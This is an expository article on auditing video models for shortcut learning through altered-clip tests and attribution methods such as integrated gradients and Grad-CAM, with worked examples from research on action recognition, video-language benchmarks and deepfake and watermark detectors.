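# Using saliency and attribution to detect shortcuts in video models, and what it costs on long videos

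## Video models, shortcuts and attribution maps

A video model is a neural network that takes a sequence of frames and outputs a label, an answer or an action. People use these models to sort footage by activity, answer questions about recordings and flag AI-generated clips. A model can get these outputs right by relying on a shortcut, a cue that has little to do with the task, such as the place where an activity usually happens. Researchers can look for shortcuts by computing an attribution map, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and checking whether the high scores fall where a person would expect them.

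The running example is a hypothetical classifier that labels clips "playing tennis" by recognizing the court. Nearly every tennis clip in its training data showed a court and hardly any other clip did, so the classifier could get the label right from the court alone and never learned the stroke. It is almost always correct on new footage from the same source, but it misses the tennis when two people rally in a car park, and it outputs "playing tennis" when a groundskeeper sweeps an empty court.

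Real classifiers can come close to this. *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applied Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, to the Video Swin Transformer classifier to map the regions that contributed to the class "playing tennis". In one clip the map marked the moving rackets, and in another it marked the court but not the players. The second clip shows that a map can mark the setting instead of the players, but two clips are too few to show how often this happens.

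### From video to tokens

A video model usually processes a clip of frames sampled from a video, most often at even intervals, rather than the whole video. TimeSformer, an early video transformer introduced in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021), used eight frames by default, one out of every 32 in the source. Such a clip covers eight to ten seconds at ordinary frame rates.

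Current models usually take far more frames. In the test settings of *RVG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which models must locate events in time, the open model Qwen3-VL receives two frames per second, up to a maximum of 768, while Video-R1-7B always receives 32. Qwen3-VL reaches its maximum at 384 seconds of video, so in longer videos its frames are further apart. In an hour-long recording they are nearly five seconds apart, and Video-R1-7B's are almost two minutes apart. The model never receives what happens between sampled frames, so an attribution map cannot score it.

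Settings also vary for the same model. According to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), MOSS-VL's developers trained it on up to 2,048 frames per video, but their released software defaults to 256. An auditor therefore needs to know which frames the model received.

Most current models then cut each frame into small squares, called patches, and turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. For a frame of H by W pixels and patches of P by P pixels, the number of patches is N = HW/P². A frame of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The tennis classifier takes 16 such frames, so its input is 16 × 196 = 3,136 tokens. TimeSformer adds a learned code for place and time to each token. It also puts an extra token, the classification token, at the front of the sequence and computes the label from that token's final state.

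A token can cover more than one frame. In *ViViT*, Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) also tried cutting the video into tubelets, blocks that span several consecutive frames. With tubelets two frames deep, the tennis clip would yield 8 × 196 = 1,568 tokens, and a map over those tokens could not separate the first frame from the second. Tubelets are still in use, and *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) cautions that a model's time steps may not match the original frames one to one.

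### Four families of model

The 3D convolutional network is the oldest of the four model families that recur in this field, and it works directly on pixels. A convolutional network for images slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and records at each place how well the pixels match it. *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019) describes how this extends to video. The frames form a block, and the kernel becomes a small box that slides through time as well as across the picture. Each layer combines only neighbouring values, so the network combines information from distant frames only after many layers.

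A video transformer works on tokens, and from the first layer on, each token can use information from any other. It does this through attention, which compares tokens in pairs and mixes their contents according to how well they match. The tennis clip needs about 9.8 million comparisons each time attention is applied, and doubling the number of frames quadruples that number. Many designs make fewer comparisons. In the version of TimeSformer that Bertasius and colleagues preferred, attention compares each patch first with patches at the same position in the other frames, then with the other patches in its own frame. On the tennis clip, this would cut the comparisons per patch from 3,137 to 214.

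State-space models replace the pairwise comparison with a running summary. Such a model processes the tokens in order. At each step it updates a hidden state, hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, and outputs yₜ = C hₜ, where xₜ is the current token and A, B and C are matrices. The computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In *VideoMamba*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built a video classifier this way. Their model computes B and C from the input, so one token can change the hidden state a lot and another hardly at all. It also runs through the sequence both forwards and backwards. On 64-frame clips it was six times as fast as a small TimeSformer with full attention and needed a fortieth of the memory.

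Video-language models answer in text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical three-part design. A vision encoder turns the frames into patch features, a small network called the merger fuses each two-by-two block of features into one token, and a large language model processes these tokens along with the question's words. A written timestamp precedes each group of frames.

Video models vary widely in how many tokens they use to represent a frame. The models that *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) compares include some that use 64 tokens per frame, some that use 256 and one that uses 545. The 64-token design condenses the whole frame through 64 learned queries, so an attribution score on one of its tokens does not correspond to any fixed part of the picture.

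In *VideoChat3*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing systems sample frames sparsely and encode each one largely as a separate image, so short movements are lost before the language model combines the frames. Such systems can therefore lose more information about motion, such as a tennis stroke, than about the setting, such as the court. Their model processes frames in groups of four and pools each group into one set of tokens.

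Some models now also combine the families. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026) describes the language model in Qwen3.5-9B as having eight layers of full attention and 24 that carry a fixed-size summary forward, much as a state-space model does.

### What counts as a shortcut, and what video adds

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on held-out data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with that layout but could only guess once the shapes moved, because it had learned location rather than shape. Nothing in the training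 pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and no test with the same layout could have exposed the mistake. They also cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise particular hospitals, for example from a metal token on the X-ray, and made reasonable predictions from how common pneumonia was at each.

Videos contain the same scene and object cues as still images, but add motion and order. The task is often about motion and order, yet models can often do without them by using static cues, which are anything visible in a single frame. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) give the example of a person playing the violin on a baseball field, whom a model may label "playing baseball". They found some bias of this kind in every type of model they tested, including video-language models. The bias is strongest when a distinctive background almost always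 appears with one action, as a toilet does with cleaning a toilet. It is weaker for playing the clarinet, which people do in many different places. Models can also rely on objects as shortcuts. In Something-Something v2, a dataset of people handling everyday things, they tend to rely on objects that appear often, according to *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025).

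A model can need only one telling frame to take a shortcut on a short clip. In long videos, a similar problem arises when a striking local segment is closely related to the question but lacks the context needed to answer it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) treats such segments as one of two common shortcut sources. If the question is who scored last in a match, any segment with a goal will look relevant.

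A segment's position in a video can also affect how well models answer questions about it. In *Video-LevelGauge*, Xia, Fu and colleagues (2025) inserted the same segment at ten different places in contexts averaging 7.2 minutes and put the same questions about it to 27 video-language models. Many of the leading open models of that time answered better when the segment came early, or when it came late, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed nearly the same throughout. This uneven use of the input becomes a shortcut when position also predicts the answer, as it does in some datasets. *SlotVTG* (2026) describes earlier work on temporal grounding, the task of finding when a described event happens, in which systems that received no video matched trained models by exploiting where the annotated moments tend to fall.

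On-screen marks such as logos, captions and watermarks can also become shortcuts. Wang, Liu and Sun (2025), in *RobustSora*, found that detectors of AI-generated video rely partly on the visible watermarks that commercial generators add to their output. These watermarks are a shortcut like the hospital's metal token, but anyone can erase one or add one to genuine footage.

With a video-language model, the cue may lie outside the video, in the wording of the question or the answer options. This may happen even though a good question about a video should require information from several frames. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tests that expectation. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) took multiple-choice items built from Something-Something v2, removed those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right in all three attempts without the video,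 and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Its accuracy on the test items without the video rose from 19.3% to 49.8%. The options still contained regularities that the original model had not used, and fine-tuning taught the model to use them. An attribution map that covers only the frames would not show that the model relies on the options.

### What an attribution map is

An attribution map assigns a score to each frame, region or token for one output of the model on one clip. For the tennis clip, the label "playing tennis" has 3,136 scores, and the label "playing badminton" would have a different set. A high score means that, by the method's estimate, the token raised the output. Many methods also produce negative scores for tokens that lowered it. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, a layer of colour over the frames.

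Adding up the 196 patch scores in each frame turns the map into a temporal profile of 16 numbers, which shows when the evidence occurs. A court that stays in view throughout would tend to produce a flat profile, and a stroke would tend to produce a peak. But the sum discards where in the frame the evidence lies, and positive and negative scores can cancel.

Attribution maps are less effective at showing the role of motion. Hiley and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a high score on an area of a frame does not reveal whether its appearance or its movement earned the score. A racket may be highlighted because of its shape or its swing. Saha and colleagues give the example of a clip of someone picking up an object, which shows them putting it down when played in reverse, even though the individual frames are the same. There is no obvious way to show, with colour laid over the frames, that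 their order decided the label.

Many papers call an attribution map a saliency map, but that term has an older meaning that can mislead newcomers. In the study of vision, a saliency map predicts where people will look. Researchers build and test these predictors with eye trackers, and engineers use them in video compression to save data by lowering the quality of the parts that viewers ignore. Such a map doesn't show what a classifier used. On a tennis clip, it would probably highlight the players and the ball, while an accurate attribution map for the classifier that relies on the court would leave them dark.

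### Reliance, location and fault

When a heatmap highlights a tennis court, three questions are easy to conflate: whether the model relies on the court, where in the input the cue is, and whether relying on it is wrong.

A video model relies on the tennis court if changing the court would change the model's output. To test this, someone can replace the court with a car park, leave the players as they were and measure how far the score for "playing tennis" drops. But they need to suspect the court first. Attribution maps are useful in an audit largely because they highlight locations in the video, which can reveal possible shortcuts nobody had thought of, such as a sponsor's logo by the net. The calculation behind a map can go wrong, so if the map highlights the court, the car park test is still needed to check whether the model relies on it.

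Context is often good evidence, so whether a model is wrong to rely on it depends on the task. Neither an attribution map nor an altered clip can show whether it is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues removed everything except the person from a classifier's input footage, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 23.3% on clips that set a person against a mismatched background, but fell from 49.9% to 23.5% on ordinary clips.

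Shin and colleagues make a similar concession about wording. A model that learns what is likely from its training data, and combines that with the video, is doing what its training rewards. They suggest judging a regularity by whether it holds outside the training data and whether the video still affects the answer. On items like those in training, the model's accuracy was 29.8 points higher with the video than without it before the extra training, and 39.8 points higher afterwards, so the video contributed more after the training. On Perception Test, a benchmark with differently written questions, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1% while accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. They conclude that the model had come to use the text in place of some of the video. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't quite prove it, since a model that can answer an item from the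 text alone may still use the video when it has one.

Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The same tennis classifier, with the same maps, can be acceptable for one use and not for another. An archive that wants to sort its recordings by sport can reasonably accept the court as evidence if all its tennis takes place on courts. A coach who wants to find every stroke in a two-hour recording cannot, because the court is in view the whole time.

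## Testing for a shortcut by altering the video

Before computing any attribution map, an auditor can look for shortcuts by altering a clip, running the model again and comparing the answers. Each altered clip requires one forward pass (a single run of the model from input to output), and the auditor needs no access to the model's internals. The tests take little compute, but their results are easy to overinterpret.

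### What each test can show

Suppose an auditor tests the tennis classifier on 500 clips, half of tennis and half of other activities filmed away from any court, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The accuracies below are hypothetical.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 96% | – |
| One frame, repeated 16 times | 94% | One frame is enough for nearly all these clips |
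| The same frames in random order | 95% | The classifier can do without their order |
| Grey frames | 50% | Nothing, for a classifier with no other input |
| Backgrounds without the people | 93% | The setting is enough |
| People on plain grey | 58% | The people are not enough, or the grey confuses the classifier |
| Tennis players in other settings, other people on courts | 9% | The background outweighs the people |
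| Clips without the court lines | 71% | The classifier relies on the lines |
| Clips without an equal area of something else | 95% | The retouching itself does little harm |

The one-frame and shuffled results show that the classifier can label these clips without motion or frame order. It might still use the stroke when it has the whole clip, since the court and the stroke both indicate the same label. A drop in accuracy would also be ambiguous, because a single frame can miss the moment that identifies the stroke, and a shuffled clip has abrupt jumps that no training clip had.

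Replacing the video with grey frames is not a useful test here, because the classifier gives every grey clip the same label, which is right half the time. The test is meant for video-language models, which can still try to answer from the question alone.

Swapping the backgrounds gives the clearest result. Accuracy falls far below 50% because the court and the stroke now indicate different labels, and the classifier usually predicts the one that matches the court. If the edited clips caused errors only because they look unnatural, accuracy would fall towards 50%.

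Removing the court lines from the video tests whether the classifier relies on them. The test needs a control, because retouching can leave traces that interfere with a classifier. Here, the same retouching elsewhere in the picture lowers the score by one point, so retouching alone can't explain the 25-point drop when the lines are removed.

An auditor also has to work out whether altering the video should change the right answer. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) flips videos left to right or plays them backwards, and sorts the questions accordingly. Flipping a video should change the answer to which way a ball travels, for example, but not to what colour the ball is. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL gave the same direction of movement for a video and for its reversal.

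Real results are less clear-cut than those in the tennis table. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) ran the masking and swapping tests on TimeSformer with UCF101, a dataset of 101 actions. Without the people, the model kept 69.2% of its normal accuracy. With only the people, on a plain background, it kept 28.9%. When the background came from a video of a different action, the model got 19.6% of the clips right, and about a third of its wrong answers were the background's action. The rest were unrelated actions, so much of the drop in accuracy probably came from confusion rather than from reliance on the background.

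They also picked out 13 actions that viewers struggle to recognise without several frames, and 13 that viewers recognise easily even when the frames are out of order. With the people removed from the video, the model kept 79.4% of its accuracy on the first group and 65.8% on the second. An action that viewers can't recognise without motion may still give a model plenty of static cues.

To reduce the bias, Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model alongside a second network that received only shuffled frames or copies of one frame, and penalised any statistical dependence between the two networks' features. On UCF101, the share of its accuracy that the model kept when the people were removed fell from 69.2% to 60.8%, so most of the bias remained. Normal accuracy fell by only half a point.

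### Static and dynamic information inside a network

All these tests compare outputs. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison inside the network, using two kinds of video pair. For a dynamic pair, the researchers rendered one video in two artistic styles, which changes colour and texture but keeps the motion. For a static pair, they kept the style and shuffled the frames, which preserves the look of each frame but destroys the motion.

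They ran both videos of each pair through a trained network and recorded its channels, the individual features that a layer computes. If a channel's values for the two videos rise and fall together across the whole dataset, the channel encodes something that the two have in common. Write S for the average of this correlation over a layer's channels. The share of channels that encode static information is then

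exp(S(static)) / [exp(S(static)) + exp(S(dynamic)) + exp(S(identical))]

and the dynamic share has S(dynamic) on top instead. The identical pairs are two copies of the same video. They always have a correlation of 1 and serve as a reference.

The last layer of SlowOnly, a 3D convolutional network trained on the action dataset Kinetics-400, scored 38.4% static and 21.4% dynamic. These shares understate the difference between the underlying correlations, which can be recovered from the formula. They are about 0.95 when the frames are shuffled and 0.37 when the style is changed, so shuffling barely altered the network's features, while changing the style altered them a lot.

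Nearly all the networks that process the video in a single stream, including transformers, relied heavily on static information. The exception was FastOnly, which was close to balanced at 30.9% static and 27.3% dynamic. It took 32 closely spaced frames as input, while SlowOnly took eight. Networks that process the video in two streams at different frame rates also captured more motion.

In an extended version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), the same group found that most networks reach their final balance of static and dynamic information in the first half of training. They also concede that their separation of the two is imperfect, because an object's motion reveals its outline, so shape counts as both.

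These networks are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A more basic limit of the method is that a network can encode static information that its output hardly uses.

### What a dataset permits and what a model does

Kowal and colleagues also examined datasets. Diving48 contains only competitive dives, which can differ by a single flip or rotation, and its creators designed it to be unsolvable from static cues. When Kowal and colleagues trained networks on Diving48 clips with their frames shuffled, accuracy fell about as little as it did on Kinetics-400. It fell much more on Something-Something v2, whose classes include moving an object from left to right and moving it from right to left.

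The retraining shows that a network can do fairly well on Diving48 without the order of frames, but not that a normally trained network ignores it. To test that, the auditor has to run the finished network on test clips with their frames shuffled.

*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well actions can be predicted from visible objects alone, without a video classifier. A vision-language model described eight frames from each video, a language model reduced the descriptions to lists of visible objects, and a third model predicted the action from the lists. Its accuracy on UCF101 was 63.3%, rising to 80.3% after training on the dataset's own lists. On Something-Something v2, the corresponding accuracies were only 5.3% and 13.6%.

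They then discarded the 73% of UCF101 test videos whose class could be reliably predicted from the objects in them, and tested 24 video classifiers on the rest. One classifier's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 57.7%, while another's fell only from 99.0% to 98.1%. Both had the same shortcut available, but the better classifier did almost as well on videos without it.

### Tests for video-language models

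An auditor testing a video-language model also has to rule out clues in the text. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of short videos that share the same objects and setting and differ only in what happens over time. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the correct answer to each flips between the videos. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, so a model that always favors the same answer scores zero, and random guessing succeeds 6.3% of the time.

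On TimeBlind's 600 pairs, people scored 98.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 48.2% and GPT-5 46.3%. The two models' ordinary accuracy was much higher, at 76.2% and 77.3% respectively. GPT-5 scored between 1.5% and 4.5% when given a single frame, shuffled frames or no video, so these shortcuts don't work on TimeBlind.

A model that scores low because it can't tell two videos apart hasn't necessarily relied on a static cue. Most of the tests used one frame per second, which gives about eight frames for an average TimeBlind video, and quick movements can fall between them. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 56.2% at five frames per second but dropped back to 49.7% at ten.

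Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, put the video and the expected answer in direct conflict. They ran five kinds of test on 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, though not every model took every test:

- **Text clues.** The questions concern cooking videos with the steps out of order, a black screen or an unrelated video. Between 56% and 70% of the models' errors were the answer that the usual order of cooking would suggest.
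- **False claims.** The prompt contains a false statement from a supposed video expert. People rejected 89.6% of these statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, which is worse than tossing a coin.
- **Expected events.** Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames.
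- **Camera movement.** The model picks one of six movements. People got 98% right, and the models between 13.7% and 24.3%, where guessing gives 16.7%.
- **Scattered frames.** Four frames replace each original frame, and each shows about a fifth of the picture in narrow strips. On questions about time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74% to 8%. People kept 97% of the answers they had got right before.

The black-screen results don't show which models ignore the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly said that the video didn't contain the answer only 9.3% of the time, the worst result of any model. Yet it was by far the best at reading the true order of steps from the reordered videos, with 69.1% correct. GPT-5-nano did best on the black screen, at 56.8%, but got only 24.5% of the reordered videos right.

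Sethuraman and colleagues argue that the failures have two causes. Either the model never encodes the relevant signal, or it encodes the signal but the text or an expectation outweighs it. To tell these apart, they trained simple classifiers to read the signal from the internal features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Classifiers for four camera movements reached 39.3% accuracy at the vision encoder, compared with 25% for guessing, and did no better in later layers. For signals that were encoded but outweighed, the classifiers succeeded at the encoder, but their accuracy fell towards chance in the last layers of the language model. Changing the later layers cannot repair the first kind of failure, because the encoder has already lost the motion information.

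Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, audited benchmarks on a much larger scale. They sampled 300 questions from each of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, or all of them where there were fewer, and had models answer from restricted inputs. They say a benchmark breaks at the first level where a restricted model scores within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is given the video, normally as 32 frames.

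| What the restricted model receives | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Options and question | 13 |
| Other questions from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| No break at any level | 38 |

So 35 of the 115 benchmarks broke without any model receiving a frame. The share was 34% among benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 and 19% among older ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the share rose because language models increasingly write the questions. But a break doesn't always mean that the shortcut works well. Some benchmarks, especially among those that broke on the options alone, are so hard that Gemini scored close to chance even with the video, so almost any shortcut would come close to its score.

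A break also doesn't show how Gemini reached its own score, since other models can reach a similar score in a different way. The shuffling results come closer to testing the models, because the same model answered with the frames in order and out of order. On the 51 benchmarks with complete results at this level, a median of 96% of the accuracy remained after shuffling. Some benchmarks do depend on order. Seven of those presented as tests of temporal reasoning remained at this level, and on six of them accuracy fell by at least a quarter.

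Song and colleagues also collected 840 hard questions on which the attacks failed. GPT-6 Astra, with tools for choosing frames and zooming in, answered 79.3% of them correctly with the video and 18.7% without it. Human volunteers scored 55.0% with the video and 17.5% without it. The strongest recent models can use video, and the low scores on TimeBlind and REVEAL came from an earlier generation of models. But a model that can use the video may still take a shortcut where its training data contained one.

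### A detector that flags still mouths

DFD-FCG detects deepfakes, which are videos with a manipulated or synthetic face. On the standard benchmark Celeb-DF v2 it has an AUC of 95.0%, meaning it scores a random fake higher than a random real video 95.0% of the time. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) ran it on recordings of real conversations and found that it tended to flag people as fake when they stopped talking.

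The study cut the conversations into four-second windows and calculated how often a silent window got a higher fake score than a speaking window of the same person. Comparing each person only with themselves meant that differences between people couldn't explain the result. Without a bias, the figure would be 50%. On RealTalk, a collection of two-person conversations from YouTube, it was 76.3% for DFD-FCG, and all 16 detectors in the study were above 50%. The largest figures came from detectors that combine information across frames.

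Listeners and speakers differ in more than their mouths, so Cascone and colleagues measured 43 features, including head movement, gaze and image quality. In 14 of their 16 comparisons, all the other features together explained at most one percentage point more of the extra false alarms than the mouth alone did.

They then edited the cue itself, using software that animates only the lips to vary how much the mouths moved in fake videos. DFD-FCG detected 93.5% of the fakes when the mouth was still, but only 50.3% when its movement was doubled. Detection stayed high when the mouth was still but wide open, so the detector was responding to movement rather than the look of a closed mouth. When they doubled the lip movement in real videos that DFD-FCG had wrongly flagged as fake, it classified 73% of them as real, compared with 24% of the unedited clips.

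The probable source is FaceForensics++, a dataset whose real videos were in the training data of all 16 detectors. Lips move about a fifth less in its fakes than in its real videos, and only about ten of 2,142 real clips have as little lip movement as a typical silent window from RealTalk. When Cascone and colleagues retrained DFD-FCG with one type of fake at a time, the figure for silent windows was 78.3% with DeepFakes, the method that dampens lip movement most, and 51.6% with FaceSwap, which leaves it almost unchanged.

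The test videos in FaceForensics++ have the same imbalance, so good results on them did not show that a detector was unbiased. Cascone and colleagues removed most of the bias from seven of eight detectors by changing only the final classification layer, and in most cases the AUC on those test videos barely changed. The biased and corrected versions had identical internal features, so measuring what the network encodes, as Kowal and colleagues do, could not have distinguished them.

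The main paper doesn't use attribution maps. Earlier studies had already linked detectors' errors to closed mouths, and Cascone and colleagues investigated this link with comparisons and edits. A map might have misled them. Many fakes alter the mouth, so a bright patch there would have suggested that the detector was using real evidence of manipulation.

### Detectors that rely on watermarks

A visible watermark is an obvious possible shortcut, and Wang and colleagues found it without a saliency map. They tested ten detectors, most of which they had trained on real videos without watermarks and generated videos with them, by adding watermarks to test videos and removing them.

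Erasing the watermark from 700 generated videos lowered the detection rate of all ten detectors, by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding a watermark from OpenAI's generator Sora 2 to 600 real videos lowered the accuracy of eight detectors on those videos by 6.4 to 9.0 points and made no clear difference for the other two. The watermark thus made the eight detectors more likely to classify a real video as AI-generated.

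Erasing a watermark replaces it with generated pixels, and a detector might react to those instead. As a control, Wang and colleagues used the same software to repaint an equal area with no watermark in it, which lowered scores by at most two points. Erasing the watermarks lowered the detection rate by 11 to 14 points for Sora 2 videos and by three to six for Pika and Open-Sora 2. When the researchers added edited watermarks to the training data, the detectors recovered three to four points in both tests.

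D3, a detector that needs no training, lost 6.6 points when the watermark was removed and 7.5 when it was added. It can hardly have learned from training videos that watermarks go with generated footage. D3 measures irregularities in how the frames change, and a fixed mark on the screen may alter that measurement. The edits show that the detectors' outputs depend on the watermark, but some of that dependence may not be learned.

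The detectors also use cues other than the watermark. DuB3D-FF, the most accurate of the ten, caught 78.4% of the generated videos with their watermarks and 69.3% without them.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In both forensic cases, the researchers suspected a particular cue and could edit it. The one-frame and shuffled tests don't require a specific cue to check, but they only narrow down the kind of cue. If the tennis classifier scores 94% on single frames, a static cue is enough to reach that score, and the masking tests show that it is in the background. It could be the lines, the colour of the court, the net or the umpire's chair, and auditors can only remove the cues they think of. Hiding each part of the picture in turn would avoid this problem, and the resulting scores would themselves be an attribution map.

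## Computing maps from gradients, relevance and attention

Hiding each of the tennis classifier's 3,136 tokens in turn would take 3,136 forward passes. Several methods score every token in far fewer passes by using values from inside the model. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input value changes. Relevance methods split the output into shares and pass them back layer by layer, and attention methods use the attention weights that a transformer computes anyway. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor can't apply them to a model that is only available through an online service.

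### The plain gradient

Let F be the model's score for one label and xᵢ one value in the clip, such as the brightness of a pixel in one frame. The gradient method gives that pixel the score

sᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass (a computation from the output back to the input) give the scores for every pixel in every frame. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Another, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over several copies of the clip with random noise added.

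The typical failure of gradients is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x grows from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although f would drop to 0 if x did.

Suppose a tennis classifier reaches its maximum score once half a court is in view. When the whole court is in view, small changes in how much of it is visible don't affect the score, so the gradient map leaves the court dark. A gradient map can therefore miss a shortcut because the shortcut has already pushed the score to its maximum.

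### Integrated gradients and the baseline clip

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, compares the clip x with a baseline x′, a clip that contains no evidence. The method fades from the baseline to the real clip in m steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the difference between input and baseline, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in f.

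With enough steps, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. For video, *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) used 50 steps and a baseline of black frames.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts written questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it used a shortcut, treating the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

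The usual weakness of integrated gradients is the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, and they suggest black for images. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution, however much the model uses it. With black frames as the baseline, a player's black shorts get no attribution. With blurred frames, the evenly coloured surface of the court gets little, because blurring hardly changes it, and the lines get most of it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists several other baselines and concludes that each has drawbacks.

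Using a frozen clip as the baseline, with the first frame repeated throughout, lets the map show what movement adds, but it can hide a classifier's reliance on a static background. If the camera is fixed, the court's pixels are the same in both clips and all score zero. The map could then show only the players, even for the classifier that relies on the court. This classifier gives the frozen clip almost as high a score as the real one, so the pixel scores add up to almost zero. That low total is a warning sign, but most heatmap software hides it by stretching the colours to fit the largest score.

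Integrated gradients can also give all the credit to one cue when a model needs two. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the first input gets all the credit. If a classifier's score depended in this way on the weaker of two cues, the court and the player, the map would show only one of them.

### Grad-CAM across frames

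Grad-CAM uses the features of a late layer instead of pixels. It builds on class activation mapping, and *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) describes both methods. A network's last convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where some pattern occurs. In certain networks, the score for a label is a weighted sum of these grids' averages. Adding up the grids themselves with the same weights shows which locations contributed to the score.

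Grad-CAM gets the weights from gradients, so it also works on networks without that structure. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, extended it to video by giving each feature map a separate weight at each time step. If A(k,t,i,j) is the value of feature map k at time step t and grid position (i,j), then

w(k,t) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂A(k,t,i,j)

L(t,i,j) = max(0, Σₖ w(k,t) × A(k,t,i,j))

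where Z is the number of grid positions. The first line averages the gradient over the grid. The second adds up the weighted feature maps and discards negative totals, which are likely to belong to other labels. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the frames.

A Grad-CAM map has as many time steps as the network's last layer, usually far fewer than the clip has frames. In *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to C3D, a 3D convolutional network that takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. The map had two time steps and a seven-by-seven grid, so each of its 98 scores covered eight frames and an area of 16 by 16 pixels. If the 16 frames spanned ten seconds, each score would cover five seconds, and the map could not separate a one-second stroke from the four seconds around it. The enlarged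 heatmap changes smoothly from frame to frame, which makes it look more precise than it is.

Mänttäri and colleagues used I3D, a network that normally reduces the time dimension to an eighth of the original number of frames. They changed two layers so that it kept half, and trained the changed network from scratch. An auditor with a finished model can't do this, because changing the layers would produce a different model from the one under audit.

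Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often marks only part of an object, or misses some of the objects when several of the same kind are present. They explain this with a hypothetical network in which three feature maps respond to parts of one object, covering 15, 4 and 2 of 80 grid positions. The gradient is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, so averaging it over the grid gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest part nearly vanishes from the map. A court covers far more of a frame than a racket does, so the same effect could make a map overstate the court. Their variant, Grad-CAM++, corrects for area. The problem doesn't arise in networks that average each feature map before computing the label's score, because the gradient is then the same at every position.

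*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) was an early video version of class activation mapping. It multiplies each feature map in the last layer by its weight for the label, drops maps with small weights, adds up the rest and enlarges the result. The evidence is a set of example clips. In one, labelled "open door", the scores stayed high where the door had been after it left the picture.

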